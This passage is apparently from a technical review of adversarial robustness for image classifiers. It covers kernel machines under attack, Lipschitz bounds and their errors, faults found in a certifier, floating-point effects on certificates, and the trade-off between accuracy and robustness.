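The two versions of the paper describe the set-up inconsistently. The 2020 version says that the test used the inverse kernel. The 2021 version labels its Nyström curves as the coordinate-wise method, which requires a product kernel, and the inverse kernel is not a product kernel. In either case, the test measured slopes and not accuracy under attack, so it supports the claim that the method can enforce a tight limit but does not show how robust the resulting classifier is.

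### Kernel machines without a Lipschitz constraint

Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines with no Lipschitz constraint and chose the settings with the best clean accuracy on validation data. They used Gaussian and Laplace kernels with three losses: squared error (kernel ridge regression), hinge loss (support vector machines) and cross-entropy (kernel logistic regression). Their main data sets were Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST). For comparison they trained fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10.

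They attacked each model with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and with an adaptive-step-size version from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They used the lower of the two accuracies for the main comparisons. Both attacks follow the cross-entropy gradient. The table gives accuracies in percent under the 100-step attack, for maximum-norm perturbations of 12/255 (about 0.05) and 20/255 (about 0.08).

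| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | 12/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | 12/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 90.5 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 80.2 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 84.2 | 30.7 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 32.5 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 74.4 | 49.5 |
| Laplace SVM | 90.0 | 55.2 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| Laplace ridge regression | 90.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 82.5 | 69.5 |
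| Laplace logistic regression | 88.2 | 63.7 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 79.2 | 62.6 |

On Fashion-MNIST, every kernel machine in the table lost accuracy far more slowly than the networks, and their clean accuracy was only slightly lower. On KMNIST the advantage was smaller, and the Gaussian SVM did worse than LeNet at both attack sizes, although Yadav and colleagues write that kernel SVMs outperform LeNets.

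Gaussian logistic regression was usually the most robust machine without adversarial training. On KMNIST, with perturbations of 40/255, it kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet, 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network and 12.5% for Gaussian ridge regression. However, the two networks had been trained against perturbations of only 16/255. The Gaussian SVM's accuracy at 40/255 is 16.2% in this comparison but 3.9% in an appendix table. Logistic regression also tended to have lower clean accuracy, and the Gaussian version reached 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST.

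Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation of each image that fools each model, by repeatedly narrowing the range between attack sizes that fail and those that succeed. On 423 KMNIST images, the median perturbation needed to fool logistic regression was nearly twice as large as for the adversarially trained networks. This comparison depends less on the choice of a single attack size, but it still relies on the attack finding a perturbation close to the smallest possible.

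The evidence on harder images is thinner. The CIFAR-10 tests covered only five pairs of classes. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five by up to 4 percentage points, but LeNet matched them under Euclidean attacks and did better under maximum-norm attacks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a Gaussian kernel machine had a clean accuracy of only 62.6%. Turning it into a recursive feature machine raised this to 82.5%. Such a machine retrains several times, each time stretching the input space along the directions in which its scores changed fastest on the training data. The stretching also makes it easier to attack in those directions. Under attacks of size 8/255, the recursive machine's accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 34.4% for the original.

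Yadav and colleagues also tested three tabular data sets, using an attack that keeps each record valid. On the Adult census data, a fully connected network was more robust than both kernel methods. Results on the other two data sets were mixed, although they describe kernel machines as more robust on both. On Phishing, the recursive feature machine beat the network at every attack size, but ridge regression lost to it at two of the three. On Bank Marketing, ridge regression beat the network at every size, but the recursive feature machine did so only at the largest.

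### Random features and a misleading attack

Random features are an alternative to Nyström sampling for compressing a large kernel machine. A random feature classifier approximates the machine by a weighted sum of waves whose frequencies are drawn from a distribution that depends on the kernel.

Yadav and colleagues found that, with a Gaussian kernel, both clean and robust accuracy rose as they increased the number of features from 10,000 to 60,000. With enough features, the classifiers often became more robust than the ordinary networks. Yadav and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on a theoretical result by Hassani and Javanmard, in which extra features reduce robustness. But that result concerns adversarially trained regression, whereas Yadav and colleagues used ordinary training, so both findings can hold.

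Gradient attacks greatly overestimated the robustness of a Laplace-kernel classifier with 50,000 features. Its accuracy on KMNIST at 20/255 was 81.1% under these attacks, but fell to 8.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of points on opposite sides of the input, in several random directions. The frequencies for a Laplace kernel come from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces very large values. The resulting waves can reverse direction within a tiny distance, so the exact gradient at a point poorly predicts how the loss changes even slightly farther away. SPSA is less affected because it compares points that are farther apart.

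For the other models they checked, SPSA found fewer successful attacks than the gradient methods, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that those models' gradients are not masked. A black-box attack that beats the gradient attack proves that the gradient attack was failing, but one that does worse is only weak evidence against masking. Here SPSA used only 16 random directions per estimate (32 for logistic regression) in a space of 784 pixels. On KMNIST at 40/255, Laplace ridge regression kept 61.4% accuracy under SPSA and 13.5% under the gradient attack, so SPSA could have missed a moderate amount of masking.

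### Kernel width and the conflicting findings

Earlier results were less favourable. Yadav and colleagues report that Wang found in a 2021 thesis that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels are not robust, and that Han and Rubinstein found in 2017 that carefully reducing the smoothness of a Gaussian kernel makes it substantially more robust.

Part of the conflict is about the standard of comparison. The Gaussian SVM in the table lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at 12/255. Most people would call that fragile, but the SVM still did far better than LeNet.

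The other part is kernel width, which controls how many training points influence a score. Suppose an input is at distance 5 from a training point of one class and 6 from a training point of another. The nearer point's kernel value is about 245 times the farther one's when σ = 1, but only 1.4 times when σ = 4. If the weights are similar in size, a narrow kernel therefore behaves much like a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point, and its decision boundary runs about halfway between examples of different classes.

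A machine with a wide kernel needs large weights of opposite sign to separate nearby points, and the contributions of these weights mostly cancel. For example, if two points are a distance of 1 apart, a Gaussian machine that scores 1 at one point and −1 at the other needs weights of ±2.5 with σ = 1 and ±32.5 with σ = 4. Small changes to the input can upset this cancellation in directions where the training data did not constrain the scores.

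Yadav and colleagues' experiments only partly agree with this account. With a Laplace kernel, a smaller width generally lowered clean accuracy but raised accuracy under strong attacks. With a Gaussian kernel, the effect varied between data sets, sometimes even in direction. They selected models, including the kernel width, for clean accuracy rather than robustness.

They also varied the smoothness of the kernel within a family that runs from the Laplace kernel to the smoother Gaussian. Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, while Fashion-MNIST showed no clear pattern. This is awkward for the Lipschitz approach because Cranko and colleagues' constraint does not apply to the Laplace kernel, which often does well under attack. However, the pattern depends on the loss. With logistic regression, the Gaussian kernel was more robust than the Laplace kernel.

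### Adversarial training can make a kernel machine steeper

Yadav and colleagues improved on ordinary logistic regression with their approximate adversarial training, which penalises the gradients of the scores at the training points. In the multiclass version, the penalty is 2ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of any class's gradient. The factor is 2 because the absolute derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores add up to at most 2.

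A general solution needs separate derivative weights for every class, or about 471 million weights for 60,000 images of 784 pixels in ten classes. Yadav and colleagues let all classes share one direction at each training point, with a different multiplier for each class. This reduces the total to about 48 million but makes the problem non-convex. Training took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet. On KMNIST, the model had 88.4% clean accuracy and 82.4% at 20/255. On Fashion-MNIST, it was the most robust model image by image but had the lowest clean accuracy.

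Reducing the slope at the training points can increase it elsewhere. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, analysed kernel regression that minimises the worst squared error within distance ε of each training point, plus λ‖f‖². They let ε and λ both shrink to zero. If λ is much larger than ε², their formula gives ordinary kernel regression. If λ is much smaller, the solution still passes through the training data but becomes flat at every training point. (The paper's list of special cases has these two the wrong way round.)

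A function that is flat at the training points must be steeper between them to fit the same targets. For example, with a Gaussian kernel (σ = 1) and targets of 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1, the ordinary solution has a steepest slope of about 2.2. The smallest-norm solution that is also flat at both points has a slope of 3.1 halfway between them and about 4.7 just outside them, so its Lipschitz constant is more than twice as large.

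Zhang and Li show for several specific cases that adversarial training without enough regularisation can produce a function with a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger prediction error on new data than ordinary kernel regression does. With a suitable regularisation strength λ, both can be smaller than in ordinary kernel regression. They suggest this helps explain why adversarially trained neural networks overfit and why stopping training early helps.

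Yadav and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 for their multiclass machines, while ε² was about 0.004 on KMNIST. Zhang and Li's theory does not apply directly, because the loss and the scaling of the penalty differ and training stopped after ten passes through the data. But the attacks searched only near test images, so they would have missed a steep region elsewhere. A Lipschitz constraint over the whole input space would exclude such regions, as in the two-point example, where a limit of L = 3 rules out the flattened solution.

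## Is an approximate bound still a guarantee?

An approximate Lipschitz constant L still gives valid certificates if it is at least as large as the true one. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L, so overestimating L only shrinks the radius, but underestimating it can produce a radius too large to be guaranteed.

The toy classifier's two scores are the two input coordinates, and its true Lipschitz constant L is 1. At the input (3, 1), the nearest point where the scores tie is 1.41 away. Estimating L as 1.25 gives a radius of 1.13, which is valid because it is less than that distance. Estimating L as 0.8 gives a radius of 1.77, which is invalid because the perturbation (−1.1, 1.1), with length 1.56, changes the scores to 1.9 and 2.1 and so changes the prediction to the second class.

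The table shows which way each method errs, leaving rounding aside. Here GᵀG is the derivative Gram matrix of a kernel machine.

| Computed value | True quantity | Error, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | Norm of a layer | Too low |
| Gram iteration | Norm of a layer | Too high |
| Product of exact layer norms | L of the network | Too high |
| Nyström estimate | λmax(GᵀG) | Too low |
| Square root of λmax(GᵀG) | L of the kernel machine | Too high |
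| Steepest slope found by a search | L of either model | Too low |

If one step of a method underestimates the Lipschitz constant and another overestimates it, the result may still be above the true constant, but proving this requires a bound on the underestimate.

### Estimates of layer norms

Small underestimates compound across layers. In tests by Delattre and colleagues, 100 steps of power iteration underestimated the norms by 0.14% on average. If every layer of a 20-layer network had this error, the certified radii would be 2.8% too long. Ten steps of Gram iteration overestimated the norms by 0.0007%, which would make the same network's radii 0.014% too short.

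More steps of power iteration reduce the error, but the estimate never exceeds the true norm, and successive estimates can be nearly equal while still far below it. For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, starting at (0.001, 1) gives three estimates in a row that round to 1.000. A program that stops when successive estimates agree to three decimal places would return about half the true norm.

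A penalty that pulls weights towards orthogonality gives no guarantee either, unless someone computes an upper bound on the layer norms after training. If the earlier 28-layer network, where each layer has norm 1.01, were certified as if L were 1, its certified radii would be 32% larger than the product bound allows.

### The Nyström constraint

The Nyström estimate measures only the part of each partial derivative that lies in the span of the landmarks' kernel functions. Projecting a vector onto a span never lengthens it, so the estimated λmax never exceeds the true one. The coordinate-wise version for product kernels never overestimates λmax either, because its estimated diagonal entries are never too large, and lowering a diagonal entry cannot raise the largest eigenvalue.

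However, λmax(GᵀG) overstates the steepest slope, which can offset the approximation error. The earlier kernel machine, with Gaussian bumps at 0 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and σ = 1, has a steepest slope of 0.88 and an exact derivative bound of 1.41. Landmarks at 0 and 1 give a Nyström estimate of 0.68, which is below the steepest slope and would produce false certificates. Landmarks at −1, 0.5 and 2 give 1.32, which is below the exact derivative bound but still a valid bound on the slope.

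This offset explains how the machine that Cranko and colleagues trained on 400 images with a limit of L = 3 could end with a steepest slope slightly below 3. The result does not prove that the limit held. The offset could have been too small with other landmarks, and the reported slope came from L-BFGS, which they describe as "only a local solver" and which can miss the steepest slope. For example, if a machine with σ = 1 has a bump of weight 1 at 0 and a bump of weight 10 at 20, a search that starts near 0 finds a slope of 0.61, while the steepest slope, near 20, is 6.1. Ten random starts make such a miss less likely but cannot rule it out, especially in 784 dimensions.

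A stable estimate does not prove that the bound holds. Cranko and colleagues once used the whole training set as landmarks and found that drawing more samples made little difference. But with a Gaussian kernel, no number of MNIST images can correct the zero estimates for the blank corner pixels, which an attacker can brighten.

Their theorem for random landmarks does limit the low error, up to a slack, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the landmarks. If the draw is good, the limit holds for every choice of weights, so training on the landmarks does not invalidate it. A bad draw can invalidate the certificates for all inputs at once. The slack must also be added to the bound on L². In the earlier periodic-kernel example, about 84,000 landmarks left a slack of 56 when the largest weight was 1. If that slack is taken at face value, a nominal limit of L = 3 guarantees only that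 L is at most √(9 + 56), or about 8.1, and every certified radius shrinks to 37% of its nominal length.

The last step of the proof, as printed in 2020, bounds how far the estimated eigenvalue can exceed the true one. But the estimate never exceeds the true eigenvalue, so the proof should bound how far it can fall below. Using the leading eigenvector of GᵀG instead of the estimate's eigenvector fixes this.

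Greedily chosen landmarks are not random, but adding them to a large enough random set would not weaken the guarantee, because a larger span cannot increase the projection error. However, Cranko and colleagues started with 15 random landmarks, far fewer than the theorem requires.

### A formally verified certifier

Even a sound formula can give a wrong result if the code has a mistake. James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray therefore wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, they prove that if the program certifies a vector of scores at radius ε, no perturbation of length up to ε changes the label of any input that produces those scores. The proof covers the code that bounds the layer norms, combines them and compares the result with the margins. It assumes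 a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Every approximation in the program, including its Gram iteration, can only overestimate. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. That average is never below √x, so stopping early still gives an upper bound. Starting from 2, the guesses for √2 are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

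Tobler and colleagues also found three faults in the certifier that Leino and colleagues had released with their GloRo training method:

- *Small weights.* To avoid dividing by zero when power iteration rescales its vector, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length, which matters when the length itself is smaller than that. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code estimated a norm of 0.00000943.
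- *Tied scores.* The code was meant to exclude the winning class from the list of rivals, but it excluded every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the code certified the input at any radius, even though the smallest change could alter the label.
- *Underflow.* With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest that 32-bit numbers can represent at full precision, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0. It then certified every input at every radius.

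An attacker could exploit the first fault without changing what a network does. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy with no protection against attacks. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel, so the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the estimated constant fell sharply. The GloRo code then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

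An attacker can exploit the second fault by using gradient descent to search for an input whose scores are all zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for their MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

The verified bounds are tight, but computing them was slow because the program stores numbers as exact fractions. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) sped up Gram iteration by doing the matrix products in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. After each product, the method computes a limit on the rounding error and adds it to the bound. Murray proved that the result is never too low, and on these three networks it differed from the exact-fraction bounds by less than one part in ten billion per layer.

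| Network | Radius | Certified with verified bound | Certified by GloRo code | Time with exact fractions | Time with 64-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 17 min | 5.5 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 83.70% | 20 min | 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 19 h | 19.5 s |

The times are for one computation per network, on two different laptops. After that, the verified program certifies each output in about 8 milliseconds. On MNIST, attacks left 97.46% of the predictions unchanged, so the share that is truly robust lies between 95.74% and 97.46%.

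The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof also assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers, which no deployed network does.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers round the result of almost every operation, and rounding breaks the Lipschitz bound. The function x + 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But in 32-bit arithmetic, moving x from 2⁻²⁴ to the next larger number, a change of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, raises the computed result by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. A slightly larger L therefore cannot account for rounding, and the certificate needs a separate allowance for it.

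The usual overestimate of L does not always leave enough room for rounding errors. Murray tested the three networks in the table and found certified inputs whose labels changed within the certified radius. The radii were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. At the standard radii, a search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 test images at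 radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes to the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. Let L now bound how fast the gap between two scores can change, and let E₁ and E₂ limit the rounding error in that gap at the original input and anywhere within distance ε of it. The certifier accepts an input only if, for every rival class,

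computed gap > L·ε + E₁ + E₂.

The exact gap at the original input is at least the computed gap minus E₁. Moving the input by up to ε lowers the exact gap by at most L·ε, and rounding at the new input can lower the computed gap by at most E₂ more. The computed gap at the new input is therefore positive if the computed gap at the original input is greater than E₁ + L·ε + E₂.

The bounds on rounding error grow from layer to layer, because each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its own norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of its inputs. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the number format.

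This certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The allowance reduced the certified share only from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. The norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times the certified radius, so even small relative errors are large compared with that radius. Murray raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95% by also running each test image through the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual errors and sizes.

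The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Each operation can have a relative error of up to 1/2,048, and the error bounds become useless when a layer adds up thousands of products. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072. Brau and colleagues raise the related concern that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's result shows how hard it is to prove certificates for a network that runs in 16 bits, though it doesn't show that LipNeXt's certificates are false.

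Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The theory also assumes standard rounding, which some hardware and software don't follow, for example when they merge several operations into one.

### Certifying the finished model

Training does not need a sound bound, because only the final weights need certificates. Tobler and colleagues recommend training with GloRo's cheap estimates and using a verified certifier afterwards. Together with Murray's rounding allowance, this gives the following procedure for a fully connected network:

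1. Train with any convenient estimate or penalty, such as power iteration or the Parseval update.
2. Freeze the weights in the number format that the deployed network will use.
3. Bound the norm of every layer except the last by Gram iteration, with a limit on its rounding error, and multiply the bounds.
4. For each pair of classes, multiply this product by the length of the difference between their two rows of weights in the last layer. The result bounds how fast the gap between their scores can change.
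5. Certify an input at radius ε only if the gap to every rival is strictly larger than ε times that bound plus the rounding allowance.

An error in step 1 can make the model less robust but cannot make a certificate false. If training used L = 1 but the final bound is 1.04, a nominal radius of 0.50 becomes 0.48, and the model needs no retraining. Networks with skip connections or normalisation also need bounds for those parts and an extension of Murray's rounding analysis.

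A kernel machine needs the same kind of final check, with an upper bound in place of the Nyström estimate. For a Gaussian kernel, the kernel norm divided by σ is such a bound, and computing it takes one pass over all pairs of centres and no landmarks. The closed form for GᵀG gives another valid bound, provided the method for finding its largest eigenvalue never underestimates it.

The difference between two classes' score functions is itself a kernel machine, whose weights are the differences between the two classes' weights. With ten classes, one can therefore bound the difference for each of the 45 pairs directly. This avoids the factor √2 and the alternating search that Cranko and colleagues used in training, which can return too low a value.

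For the inverse kernel 1/(2 − x·y), Cranko and colleagues use the kernel norm itself as the bound on L. This bound is correct if all inputs have length exactly 1, but it can fail when a perturbation moves an input inside the unit ball. On a line, for example, the inputs 1 and 0.9 are 0.1 apart, while their kernel functions are 0.149 apart. To cover the whole ball, the norm must be multiplied by √3, or about 1.73. For a five-layer kernel, which applies the kernel formula five times, the factor rises to √11, or about 3.3.

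Two gaps would remain. First, Murray's rounding analysis covers only activations that computers evaluate without rounding, so it excludes the exponential in a Gaussian kernel. Rounding could matter for kernel machines with wide kernels, because their large positive and negative weights nearly cancel. Second, Cranko and colleagues' CIFAR-10 machine took its input from a residual network, so certifying the photographs themselves would also require an upper bound on that network's Lipschitz constant.

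## Why can a Lipschitz constraint lower clean accuracy?

If the classes lie some distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz function can separate them without error, so a limit on slope does not by itself prevent accurate classification. When constrained networks lose accuracy on such data, the cause must be the layers that enforce the limit, the loss function, the size of the network or the amount of training data. Experiments suggest that the main causes are the loss function and the amount of data.

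### What a 1-Lipschitz function can fit

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) start from a rescaling argument. If the scores of any trained network have a finite Lipschitz constant L, dividing them all by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network. The highest score stays the highest, so the rescaled network makes the same predictions as the original and has the same clean accuracy and true robustness. To show that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit almost anything, Béthune and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels.

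Rescaling does not enlarge the certified radii. If g has L = 10,000 and a margin of 10, the radius is about 0.0007 both before and after rescaling. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that when two training points of different classes are very close, a classifier that fits both must be steep near them. This is true if the scores have a fixed size, since scores of 1 and −1 at points 0.01 apart need a slope of 200. With a slope of 1, the scores can be 0.005 and −0.005, which still have the right signs. In classification, close points therefore force a small radius but not an error. In regression, a 1-Lipschitz function cannot match a target such as x² where the target's slope exceeds 1.

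If the classes are separated, the margins don't have to be tiny either. Leino and colleagues' theorem uses the signed distance to the decision boundary as the score, which gives every input a certified radius equal to its full distance from the boundary. The boundary can have any shape. For example, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a closed curve with many sharp corners.

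Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether real image classes are separated in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the maximum norm.

| Data set | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance between training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
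| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN. Every distance is more than twice the attack size, so the regions an attacker can reach from differently labelled images do not overlap.

Yang and colleagues then prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation smaller than r. The classifier picks the nearest class, as in Leino and colleagues' theorem, but the guarantee covers whole classes, not just a finite set of points. An input moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others.

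The measurements cover particular collections of images, and unseen images of different classes may be closer together. They also use the maximum norm. The Euclidean distance between two images is never smaller than their maximum-norm distance, so CIFAR-10 images of different classes are also at least 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance. Half of this lower bound is 0.106, which is less than the usual radius for Euclidean certificates, 36/255 (about 0.141). The actual Euclidean distances are probably much larger than the bound, because two photographs usually differ in many pixels.

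### The case for an inherent conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some tasks force a choice between robustness and accuracy. Their toy model has two equally likely labels, y = 1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y in, say, 95% of cases and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000. Each is normally distributed with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1, so it is mostly noise.

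The average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. The sign of the strong feature is right only 95% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak-feature average to −0.03y, which lowers that classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The same attack can't flip the sign of the strong feature, so the classifier that uses only that feature stays at 95%.

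No cleverer combination avoids the problem. If the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

At 99% clean accuracy and p = 0.95, this is 19%. The proof uses the fact that an attacked input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unattacked input of the other class with a wrong strong feature. A very accurate classifier must rely on the weak features for those rare unattacked inputs, so it also relies on them when an attacker has reversed them.

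The theorem applies only if the attack is at least twice as large as the weak features' mean, which is 0.03 here, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If the strong feature were always right (p = 1), it alone would be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues add that the model's two classes overlap, as normal distributions do, whereas the image classes they measured are more than two attack sizes apart. The theorem therefore does not show that accuracy and robustness conflict on those data sets at those attack sizes. It may well apply to tasks in which some inputs are truly ambiguous.

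The conflict in this example also depends on the maximum norm, which lets the attacker change all 10,000 weak features at once. A Euclidean perturbation of length 1 can lower the averaging classifier's accuracy only to 97.7%, but it can bring the strong feature to zero. Under the Euclidean norm, averaging is therefore both more accurate and more robust.

### What the layers can represent

Even if a suitable function exists, a network made of constrained layers may be unable to express it. For example, the absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz, and an unconstrained ReLU network represents it exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights of the two layers are (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with norm √2, so scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2.

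With one hidden layer, no other choice of weights does better. When a hidden unit switches on or off, the slope of the output changes by the product of that unit's incoming and outgoing weights. With both layers at norm 1 or less, these changes add up to at most 1, but the slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero. Brau and colleagues cite Anil, Lucas and Grosse's more general result that norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent |x| while preserving the size of the gradient.

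MaxMin, the activation that sorts pairs of numbers, removes this obstacle. To compute |x|, the first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer takes the inner product with (1, −1)/√2. Both layers' weight vectors have norm 1. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with GroupSort, the general form of MaxMin, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. However, their proof constrains the inner layers in the maximum norm, and Brau and colleagues note that the result does not immediately carry over to the Euclidean norm used for certification.

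ReLU also works if the layer has a suitable skip connection. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x ↦ x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖²,

a family closely related to the SLL layer. With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|, and a change of sign finishes the job.

Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as desired. This first theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not separately limit its initial linear map. It therefore does not cover existing networks, which restrict that map to norm 1.

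A second theorem constrains every part of the network explicitly and needs a width of only d + 3 for inputs with d coordinates, which is 787 for MNIST. It uses the fact that a 1-Lipschitz function made of flat pieces can be written as a maximum of minimums of linear functions, none steeper than 1. The network carries a copy of the input and three working numbers. It computes one linear function at a time, compares it with the current minimum, and keeps a running maximum of the finished minimums. The theorem sets no limit on depth, and a complicated function could need a very large number of layers.

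Murari and colleagues' result guarantees that the approximating network is 1-Lipschitz only when it has a single output, but a ten-class classifier has ten scores. Ten single-output networks can run side by side, but the gap between two scores can then change at a rate of up to 2 instead of √2, so the certified radii are 29% shorter for the same margins. Limited expressiveness therefore handicaps plain ReLU layers, but it is a weak explanation for the accuracy that MaxMin and residual networks lose.

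### How the loss sets the balance

Many training methods divide the scores by a temperature T before applying cross-entropy. This also divides the Lipschitz constant by T, so training a 1-Lipschitz network at T = 0.05 is equivalent to training a network with L = 20 at T = 1. A 1-Lipschitz network trained at the default T = 1 is therefore strongly constrained, even if nobody chose that deliberately.

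Suppose a training set has ten inputs on a line, nine of class + at x = 0 and one of class − at x = 0.2. The classifier has a single score f(x) with a slope of at most 1, and its sign gives the label. The loss for each input is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)/T)), where y is 1 for class + and −1 for class −. The two scores can differ by at most 0.2, and minimising the average loss gives:

| Temperature | Score at 0 | Score at 0.2 | Accuracy |
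|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 2.22 | 2.02 | 90% |
| T = 0.05 | 0.164 | −0.036 | 100% |

At T = 1, raising the nine correct scores lowers the loss by more than misclassifying the tenth input adds. A classifier that satisfies the constraint can label all ten inputs correctly, but its loss is higher at this T. At T = 0.05, raising the nine scores past 0.16 barely lowers the loss, so training classifies the tenth input correctly too. Training switches between these two outcomes at about T = 0.07. The certified radius of the nine inputs is 2.22 at T = 1 and 0.164 at T = 0.05, but the larger radius includes the tenth input and so guarantees that it gets the wrong label.

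As the temperature T grows, the loss becomes nearly linear in the scores, so minimising it roughly maximises the average margin, with wrong answers counted as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that with two equally weighted classes, a classifier that maximises this average can have an error rate close to one half, even if the classes do not overlap. A very small T makes training behave much as it does without a constraint. An unconstrained network can drive cross-entropy to zero only by making its scores and Lipschitz constant grow without limit. With a well-chosen temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

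Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested the effect of the loss on a single 1-Lipschitz architecture. They divided the scores by their own standard deviation plus a constant t before applying cross-entropy with an offset. When t = 0, shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the absolute size of the margins does not matter. With this setting, the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to an ordinary convolutional network, but 0% certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. With t = 0.1, the same architecture reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. No value of t gave good results on both measures.

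### Varying L directly

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) kept the temperature at 1 and varied L instead, training constrained networks based on ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages, with certificates at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and AutoAttack at the larger radius of 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Network | Clean | Certified | Under attack | Calibration error |
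|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 | 23.0 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 13.5 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 3.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 | 1.6 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 | 5.5 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
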